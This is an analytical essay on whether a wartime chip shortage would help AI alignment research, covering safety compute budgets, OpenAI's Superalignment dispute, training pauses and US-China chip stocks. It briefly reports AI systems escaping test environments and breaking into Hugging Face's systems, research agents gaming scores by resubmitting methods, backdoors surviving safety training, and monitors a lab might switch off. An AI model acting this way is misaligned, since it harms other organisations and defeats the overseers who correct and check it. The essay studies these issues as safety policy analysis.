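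Training experiments on frontier models depend even more on access. Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's released version. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's usual procedure, although that procedure has to address much more than these ten failures. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the experiment, even with enough chips, because it required access to the early version of Opus.

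Evaluations can be short and use little compute, but Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when an agent has been working for days. Researchers might need many such runs to see a rare failure once. Investigating a failure also takes compute. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts estimated that OpenAI's investigation used $4 million to $15 million of compute, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That much money would rent between 170 and 620 H100s for a year. OpenAI can easily afford this, but 620 H100s for a year is about three-quarters of the compute that all the H100s and H200s at Harvard's Kempner Institute could supply in that time.

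Monitoring competes most directly for chips. In August, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work, which adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this. The system covers only part of OpenAI's work, so the increase in the company's total compute cost is smaller.

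This monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute that risky research needs, so a lab with 100 units of compute for such research could use only 83 for the research itself (100 ÷ 1.2). Normally, about ten weeks of growth in the world's chip stock would make up the difference. During a halt in deliveries, no new chips would arrive to do so, and the lab could do 20 percent more research on the same chips by switching the monitors off. AI Futures Project also cites monitoring as safety work that may need large amounts of compute while a system is running.

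### People, ideas and stronger models

If alignment research mostly lacks people and good ideas, a chip shortage would do it little harm. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck, and that Anthropic has many more promising directions than people to pursue them.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives an example of a problem that chips alone don't solve, because researchers also need to know what to look for. Canale planted a backdoor, a harmful behavior that a secret trigger sets off, in open models of five sizes. Training removed the backdoor quickly when Canale knew the trigger, but when the safety training didn't use the trigger, the backdoor survived in four of the five models. This was a small pilot, though, and a better method of searching for triggers might itself need a lot of compute.

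A shortage would also have little effect on capabilities research that needs little compute. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for limiting the compute that labs use for capabilities, and they treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. They may be right about most of these activities, but a researcher who thought of a much better training method during a shortage could work out a lot of it on paper, just as alignment theorists could with their own ideas.

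Other people think the most important failures will appear only in the strongest models. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests that alignment research may achieve the most when AI is close to the dangerous capabilities, because researchers could then experiment on something like the real problem and get more help from AI. AI Futures Project also considers time late in an intelligence explosion much more valuable than time early on.

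If alignment researchers need to study more capable models than today's, a halt in chip deliveries would give them extra years, but only with models too weak to show the problems that matter most. This objection is weaker if Amodei is right that researchers could learn far more from today's models than anyone has so far.

Gan's model of a frontier lab gives a rough idea of when the extra time would come. With normal growth in compute, the lab spends about 15 of its 18 months on the first half of the capability range and 3 on the second. If chip deliveries stop at the start, the two halves take about 24 and 8 months. About two-thirds of the extra time comes while models are weaker, but the time with stronger models more than doubles.

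If the stronger models need larger training runs than the old chips allow, though, researchers would have no extra time with them at all.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

The limit on human researchers matters less if AI agents can do the work. Wen and colleagues tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

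The result didn't carry over to a large model. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly. Still, methods that work on a model with 4 billion parameters need testing on larger ones, and only the labs can run those tests on their own best models.

The agents in the later project by Chen and colleagues did better at this. They closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score on each of the ten failures, and their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed ideas and had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result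 was the best of about 150 attempts per failure. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

A revised version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The limit to "well-characterized" failures matters because the agents need a score they can try to improve. frmsaul notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026) that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and that it is hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

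This may explain why studies seem to disagree about whether agents need people. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which was about creating benchmarks, people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Agents seem able to raise a score without much help, but they still seem to need people to decide what it should measure.

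Automating alignment research makes it depend more on compute, because AI agents run on chips. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid people. Five agents working for the full 48 hours on each of ten failures would cost $9,600, more than four times the $2,200 cost of training the small models. Running the agents therefore probably took more compute than the experiments they designed, though the price of using a model includes the seller's profit.

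Agents also run many more experiments than people do. The human researchers contributed 30 ideas in total, while the agents tried more than that on almost every one of the ten failures. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could compress months of research into hours. At $22 an hour each, 10,000 agents working around the clock would cost about $1.9 billion a year, enough to rent 80,000 H100s. Those chips are 0.2 percent of the world's stock, so a large lab could find them even in a long shortage if it wanted to, but no university could. Experiments on frontier models would cost far more than these did.

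Some kinds of alignment research will become dependent on chips sooner than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments, conceptual research and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Experiments are the easiest to automate, and they require many of the same skills as automating capabilities research. A shortage would probably slow both in much the same way. Conceptual research is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress, so people would continue to do most of it. Direct alignment work includes checking training data and supervising a model while it trains. Like monitoring, it can use as many chips as a lab is willing to give it.

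A halt could help in one respect. Cotton-Barratt expects that AI may produce a lot of experimental alignment research before it is any good at conceptual work, which makes it more urgent to specify what the experiments should measure. If chips were scarce, these experiments would come later, and people who kept their jobs through the war would have longer to choose the right measures.

### Whether the share or the amount of compute matters

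Gan's model assumes that safety research depends on the share of compute a lab gives it, not on the amount. Each month the lab's safety knowledge grows by

σ × [½ + ½ × √(*s* / *s*₀)]

Here *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety research, *s*₀ is the usual share of 5 percent, and σ is how much the lab learns in a month at share *s*. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and could come, for example, from studying models that customers already use. The other half rises with the square root of *s*, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth.

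The size of the lab's chip stock doesn't appear in the formula. If deliveries stop and the lab still gives safety 5 percent of its compute, the expression in brackets still equals 1, so a year of safety work adds 12σ with or without new chips. With Gan's value for σ, 0.086, safety research halves the danger at any given level of capability about every eight months. Gan didn't measure this value but chose it to match a judgment that a year's pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

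This is close to the best case for the forced-pause argument, because safety researchers would work at full speed throughout the 13.7-month delay that Gan's equation gives for a halt from the start.

They gain less if the amount of compute matters. Gan mentions a version in which the half of safety learning that uses compute also grows with the square root of the lab's total compute, but Gan uses this version to study when a lab should spend its safety compute. The same change can also show what happens in a freeze. In the table below, the lab always gives 5 percent of its compute to safety, its total compute normally doubles every six months, and one unit is a month of safety work at the starting speed.

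| How safety learning responds to the amount of compute | Safety work done by the endpoint, normal growth | Safety work done by the endpoint, no new chips | Gain from the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (Gan's assumption) | 18.0 | 31.7 | 13.7 |
| Half of it rises with the square root of compute | 24.8 | 31.7 | 6.8 |
| All of it rises with the square root of compute | 31.7 | 31.7 | 0 |
| All of it rises in proportion to compute | 60.6 | 31.7 | −28.9 |

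The gain disappears in the third case because capability research in the model also rises with the square root of compute. In the last case, the lab takes over a year longer to reach powerful AI but does only about half the safety work it would otherwise have done by then.

A reasonable argument supports Gan's assumption. Testing a safety method on a model twice as large takes roughly twice the compute. If models grow as fast as the chip stock, a fixed share of a lab's compute is enough for about the same number of tests on the newest model every year. If the chip stock stopped growing, models would too, so the lab could run as many tests as before.

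Canale's measurements suggest that this is only partly right. In data on small models trained to resist attacks, the compute needed to push the attacks' success rate below 10 percent grew with model size to the power 0.6. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much compute (10^0.6). A lab with ten times the chips and the same safety share could then carry out 2.5 times as many such fixes, and a freeze would prevent that increase. For sycophancy, Canale estimated an exponent of 0.89, close enough to 1 that the result was inconclusive. If the exponent were 1, a fixed share would cover no more fixes as the lab grew, as Gan assumes.

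These exponents describe how much compute it takes to fix known problems, not to discover new ones. Gan's assumption also fits human researchers better than agents. When chip deliveries stop, a lab keeps its people but loses the thousands of extra agents it would have run on the new chips. For alignment research today, the second case in the table seems the most plausible, since people still choose the problems and most published experiments on small models use little compute. As agents take over more of the work, the third case becomes more likely. A shortage would then delay powerful AI without adding to the alignment research done before it arrives.

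## How frontier labs divide compute between safety and capabilities under pressure

In Gan's model, safety research gets 5 percent of a lab's compute whether or not new chips arrive. If deliveries stopped, a real lab could immediately cut that share to zero or triple it. Because only the labs can experiment on their own best models, this choice could determine whether a shortage helped alignment research at all.

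Labs ration compute even in peacetime. In a filing that Gan cites, Anthropic states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Its teams therefore compete for chips even as new ones arrive. The best-documented case of such competition was at OpenAI.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members.

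*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that share. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" compute. Company leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team did publish experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

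Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources told Kahn that the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. Nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said that the problem began when the team was founded.

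According to a Tech Brew summary, The New Yorker in April 2026 put the team's actual share of compute at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

OpenAI's shortfall is hard to measure exactly because the company never told the team how to count the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not what it acquired later. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its compute grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 7 percent of the total a year later and less than 1 percent by July 2026.

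OpenAI later told US senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company and was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said many teams would contribute. It also gave the company until mid-2027 to deliver. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any figures that would let outsiders check, and if it intended to honor the pledge, it had little reason to keep refusing compute to the team it had called its main research bet.

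When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They emphasized testing models then in development much more than theoretical work on future ones. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. The move may have brought them closer to the models they needed to study, but it also made their compute harder to count.

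The refusals came during the H100 shortage, when OpenAI was delaying products for lack of GPUs. OpenAI refused the team even though it was asking for a small part of the company's compute. This is decent evidence of how a lab treats long-term alignment research when chips are scarce, although it involves only one company, which had an unusual leadership crisis, and comes largely from anonymous sources.

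In 2023 the team was preparing for systems that didn't exist, so OpenAI could neglect it without harming any product. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers, and OpenAI needed some safety work just to keep training. Altman's opinions may have changed less than his company's circumstances. A few months before the break-in, he told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional ...", according to Tech Brew.

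### What labs spend on safety now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that the company excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for harmful uses of its models. But the 6 percent covers all safety research, so alignment alone may have received less. The sample is also only one week long, and a large training run starting or finishing that week could have changed the share.

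Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small effort. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to You. If research and development took 70 percent of that, 6 percent of the research budget would be about $420 million a quarter. At October's price, that would rent about 70,000 H100s around the clock, nearly ninety times the number of H100s and H200s at Harvard's Kempner Institute. A lab that halved its safety budget in a war would still have far more compute for safety than almost any group outside the labs.

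Two outlets disagree about what a second figure from the same week, about 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share when Anthropic counted only research led by AI. EconoTimes reports it as the share of Anthropic's total research compute used for AI-driven work. If IT之家 is right, Anthropic's safety research already relies on AI agents more than its other research does, and a chip shortage would affect safety research more.

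Monitoring relies more on chips than on people. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look, and only about 50 went to a human reviewer. People could not replace the monitors if the company switched them off to save compute.

Outsiders can't yet check any of these numbers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures. It also warns that the figures would probably shift if labs coordinated a slowdown.

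No other frontier lab seems to have published a comparable figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research, training and inference, but doesn't separate safety from capability work. In Dean and Larsen's example lab, 4 of the 70 units for research go to work that doesn't advance capabilities. That share is close to Anthropic's 6 percent, and Dean and Larsen also count mixed work as capability research, but their numbers are only illustrative.

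Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, looked at what labs publish rather than how they divide compute. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Finke also says that safety researchers at DeepMind seem to report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, though this is only personal testimony.

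These trends are weak evidence of how labs divide compute. In the comments on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one reader objected that labs rarely publish research that makes their frontier models more capable but are often willing to publish safety work. A lab could therefore publish mostly safety papers while using nearly all its compute for capabilities. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main models, which lowers its apparent safety share. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had missed and agreed to add in a new version. The apparent decline at Anthropic might disappear once those posts are counted.

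### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI has recently moved compute toward safety under pressure. A model it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company's researchers took about a week to notice. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company said it did this to make the technology safe.

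OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that the company had restarted part of this work by the time of the announcement, but that its largest planned run was still on hold. Meanwhile, OpenAI used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and to test its safeguards. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

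Altman also said that getting AI safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, by 杨, reports that OpenAI was moving many researchers and a lot of compute to alignment and monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources toward safety. None of these accounts gives an amount, so the shift could have been anything from a few percent of OpenAI's compute to most of what the pause freed.

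OpenAI began a second, broader pause on September 20, after a model in a closed test environment reached the internet. The company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

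OpenAI did this when investors were already unhappy. Its revenue grew 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was earning much more. Some people online suspected that the August pause was marketing or a cover for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't rule that out, but a company with impatient investors doesn't lightly delay its largest training run. The pauses are good evidence that a frightened lab can put safety first for a few weeks.

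The pauses are weaker evidence about a chip shortage because they created spare compute. Chips that had been training models had no better use, so safety researchers could use them without taking them from anyone. OpenAI also needed better monitoring and alignment before it could resume its largest runs, which made safety work the fastest way back to capability research. In a shortage, every chip would have another use, and more safety work wouldn't speed up deliveries of new chips.

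OpenAI also lost little by pausing while its supply of chips was growing. If its compute triples each year, it grows by about 4 percent in two weeks, and the company could use the additional chips when training resumed. OpenAI also kept selling access to its existing models. A war could stop that growth for years and threaten those sales.

Fear of another accident would continue in a war and might protect some safety work. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that before the break-in the company already had tools that could have caught the system's behavior. It hadn't used them in that test because it had underestimated the system. Labs short of chips would have another reason to make the same mistake.

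A smaller episode in September resembles a chip shortage more closely. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of OpenAI's new Astra model strained its compute, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect service for existing ones. Since OpenAI put existing commitments ahead of new ones, safety researchers in a shortage would probably do better with a firm allocation than with a request for more, though Siddiqui doesn't report what happened to research.

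### What a lab would gain by cutting safety

Taking compute from safety research would not speed up a lab's other work very much. Dean and Larsen's example lab uses 66 of its 100 units of compute for capability research, 4 for research that doesn't advance capabilities (treated here as safety research) and 19 to serve customers. The table shows how the speed of capability research would change under Greenblatt's formula and if AI agents did all the research.

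| The lab's choice | Units for capability research | Change in speed, labor unchanged | Change in speed, proportional to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts safety research to zero | 70 | +3% | +6% |
| Stops serving customers | 85 | +12% | +29% |
| Raises safety to 25 units, all from capability research | 45 | −16% | −32% |
| Gives 70 units to customers, 25 to safety and 5 to capability research | 5 | −69% | −92% |

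A manager who looked only at this table would leave safety research alone, because ending it would gain so little. Monitoring would be more tempting to cut. If a system like OpenAI's covered all of a lab's capability research, switching it off would speed up that research by 9 percent under Greenblatt's formula. A lab might reasonably decide that preventing another break-in matters more than the speedup. But the Superalignment team lost disputes over amounts of compute that were small for OpenAI, so safety work can lose compute even when it uses little.

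Customers could put more pressure on research than rivals do. OpenAI's operating costs in the second quarter were nearly three times its revenue. If a war frightened off the investors who cover the difference, OpenAI would need to earn much more from the chips it had. It could raise prices, move chips from research to serving customers, or both. Moving chips would shrink both safety and capabilities research, and safety researchers would have to argue for their share of a smaller budget against colleagues who could promise a better product.

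The effect of rivalry between labs is harder to judge. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* concerns a company that has long presented itself as more careful than its rivals. Sarah Myers West of the institute says that under its old policy, Anthropic would have stopped building models whose capabilities outran its ability to control them. If competition weakened that promise while chips were plentiful, a promise to reserve compute for safety might not last long in a war. However, a shortage would also stop rivals from getting ahead by buying more chips. A lab that kept its safety research would fall only a few percent a year behind one that dropped it.

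Safety work is most likely to survive if it also improves products. A company that sells AI agents needs them to follow instructions and not delete its customers' files, so it would pay for reliability research even in a bad year. Research on whether a much stronger future model might deceive its supervisors lacks that commercial demand. Altman and Brockman's emphasis on current models in 2024 suggests that OpenAI would keep the research that helps its products. A lab could hold its published safety share at 6 percent throughout a war while shifting its safety research from long-term alignment to fixing this year's products.

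### Minimum shares for safety

A rule could take some of this choice away from the labs. Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety, according to EconoTimes. AI Futures Project proposes eventually requiring each lab to give safety at least 25 percent of its compute, alongside the 70 percent minimum for customers. Under this proposal, a lab could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use.

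The example lab would need 21 more units to reach 25 percent, and it uses only 19 to serve customers, so capability research would have to provide at least some of them. In the main case of Gan's model, a lab loses less by taking safety compute from customers, provided they can use the chips that capability research eventually frees. Once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute, the lab loses less by taking the compute from capability research instead. Gan estimates from one lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which is enough to favor taking the compute from capability research.

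The timing of safety work also matters. In Gan's model, when customers pay for that work, a constant safety share of about 15 percent of compute cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. A schedule that costs customers the same but starts with more than a third of compute in safety, then falls to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range, cuts it to 51 percent. These percentages rest on untested assumptions about risk. Starting early would still have some advantage in a shortage, because what researchers learn early can make every later model safer. But early safety work also costs less in the model, partly because the lab's chip stock is still small and growing, and that reason wouldn't apply in a shortage because the stock wouldn't grow.

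Someone also has to decide what counts as safety research. Westover and Sheffield think the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly, and want rules that still work when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than let a capability project pass as safety research.

AI Futures Project proposes that labs spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results of everything they run on it, along with nearly all the code. A lab could still use that compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if labs wasted it, and rise once the system worked. AI Futures Project acknowledges that labs might keep their best code and models out of these experiments to avoid leaking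 them, which would make the research less useful.

That method of enforcement looks unlikely to survive a war with China. American officials would not want labs to publish code and results from work on their newest models, and could easily classify that work. AI Futures Project proposes that auditors instead check privately that the compute goes to safety. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit errors in a lab's reported compute to about 6 percent of its total, even if the lab tried to cheat. Auditors could then enforce a 25 percent minimum reasonably well. But 6 percent is more than the example lab's entire safety budget, so auditors might not notice if a lab with a small safety program abandoned it.

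The government would also have less reason to enforce the rule. In discussing its separate limit on risk, AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could relax its standards if China accelerated. In a war, officials would probably assume China had accelerated. The minimum for customers might be easier to maintain, since the armed forces are customers too.

A lab can also commit to a fixed amount of compute, as OpenAI did. That amount became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as it bought more chips. If deliveries stopped, the share would stop shrinking because the total would no longer grow. The commitment would also be harder to keep, because the lab would most want the chips back in those years.

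Requiring labs to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety would slow capability research by at least 16 percent in the example lab, and a government at war would probably suspend the requirement. A minimum of about 5 percent would be more likely to stay in force. Anthropic uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety, which is perhaps 4 percent of all its compute, so it would have to add very little. Even a lab that had used none for safety would lose only a few percent of its research speed. If Congress passed such a minimum before a war, with private audits instead of publication, safety researchers would at least not have to compete for their chips every quarter.

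## Whether the shortage would slow all countries and companies equally

A lab that slowed down for safety would gain little if a rival kept going at full speed. The United States would lose far more new chips than China in a war over Taiwan. Companies that own chips would be better placed than those that rent them.

### American and Chinese compute after a cutoff

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Applied to a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, those shares come to about 29 million in the United States and 4 million in China, or roughly seven to one. Parrack estimated nine to one.

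A war would close some of China's sources of compute. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's stock of chips at the end of 2025. Those chips would keep working, but no more would arrive. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* finds that if Washington blocked this remote access, stopped the smuggling and withdrew export licenses for Nvidia's H200, the American advantage in 2027 would be twelve to one instead of six to one. A war would probably cut off much of this supply at once.

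The gap in new chips is wider still. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia about 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* separately estimates Huawei's computing power at about 4 percent of Nvidia's this year, falling to 2 percent in 2027. But a war would cut off most of Nvidia's production, while Huawei would still have SMIC, the Chinese foundry that now makes most of its processors.

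Huawei is not fully self-sufficient, because it still depends on foreign memory. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower type that Chinese factories can supply, and the rest need foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year. Without foreign memory, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

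Chinese memory production is growing quickly from a very low base. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in volume yet. The largest, CXMT, should grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses. That would let Huawei make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese memory alone.

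The United States would have the opposite problem. If the fighting stayed away from South Korea, it would have enough memory but too few processors and too little packaging. Besides TSMC's site in Arizona, the country has Intel's advanced fabs and one that Samsung has been building in Texas. There are no good public figures for how many AI chips these plants could finish without Taiwan. President Trump expects the country to have half of chip manufacturing by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that new plants will matter soon enough, partly because of labor and water shortages.

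American chipmakers could match Huawei by producing just 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. It is uncertain whether they could manage even that in the first year of a war, particularly because China supplies some of what they need. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, China supplies just over 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, but about 90 percent of the rare earths they need. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* calls full American self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers that chipmakers have tested in advance.

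### Beijing's preparations

China already gets fewer advanced chips from Taiwan than it did a few months ago. New American rules that took effect on November 19, 2026 led TSMC to suspend orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers without export licenses. Some of those designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until that day, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

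Beijing may make China's break with foreign chip suppliers permanent. Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at overseas foundries, including TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations takes this as a sign that China already assumes it will have to build its AI industry without Taiwan. Chinese companies are also buying less from Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent expect to favor domestic chips in their 2027 budgets, though Tencent had previously planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips that year, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026).

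These steps hurt Chinese AI now but would leave it with less to lose in a war. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China becomes independent of Taiwan well before the United States does, any disruption there, including a natural disaster, would hurt the American side more.

Epoch AI's estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States seems to suggest the opposite. But Epoch AI traced chips through the whole economy, including those that end up in other products, so the estimate is a better measure of how much a war would hurt Chinese industry than of who would have more AI chips afterward. A damaged economy could still leave China with less money for AI.

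### Whether China could catch up

Some people expect the United States to stay ahead because it starts with many more chips. In the simulation in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, the theft of an important model shrinks the American lead to three months, but the United States keeps its lead if the theft never happens. In a second version, where research speed rises in proportion to compute, the Chinese lab catches up in about three years even though the US government gives the leading American lab its rivals' chips.

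China might catch up if its chip factories kept running. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less, since a blockade would make production harder but stopping it might require bombing the factories. This is plausible for factories that already operate, but it is less clear that China could keep building new ones, because its chipmakers still rely on foreign machines and chemicals that an embargo would cut off.

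Epoch AI's production estimates allow a rough check on both views. The table below, in millions of H100-equivalents, assumes that deliveries from Taiwan stop at the end of 2026. China adds 0.5 million in 2027, 1 million in 2028, 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is the middle of an optimistic range Epoch AI gives for Huawei, and the 2029 figure is interpolated. In the limited-supply case, American buyers get 0.5 million in 2027 and twice as many each year after that.

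| End of year | US stock, no new chips | US stock, limited supply | China's stock | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29 | 29 | 4 | 7.3 to 1 |
| 2027 | 29 | 29.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 to 6.6 |
| 2028 | 29 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 to 5.5 |
| 2029 | 29 | 32.5 | 9.5 | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| 2030 | 29 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 1.2 to 1.5 |

Hardly anything changes for the first two years. China would need several years of wartime factory building to get close, and by then production outside Taiwan could have recovered much faster than the limited-supply case assumes. If embargoes held China to a million a year after 2028, the United States would still have four to five times as much compute at the end of 2030. The optimistic path may also be too low in one respect, because it includes only Huawei, and other Chinese designers could add up to 50% more. Rhodium Group's projections, which don't assume a war, also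 depend on Chinese production. Under strict controls, they put the American advantage in 2030 between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1, depending on how well China's factories expand.

Raw totals also overstate the usefulness of Chinese hardware. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing power of an H100, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. China also lacks a very large cluster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Beijing could pool smaller sites through the national computing network described in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, but training one model across distant data centers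 is harder than training it in one place.

But who is ahead doesn't depend on compute alone. The American lead in models is generally thought to be a matter of months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, despite the sevenfold lead in chips. Chinese labs can learn from American models and sometimes copy their outputs. If a shortage slowed the American labs and the copying continued, the gap in models could close well before the gap in chips.

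### Owners and renters

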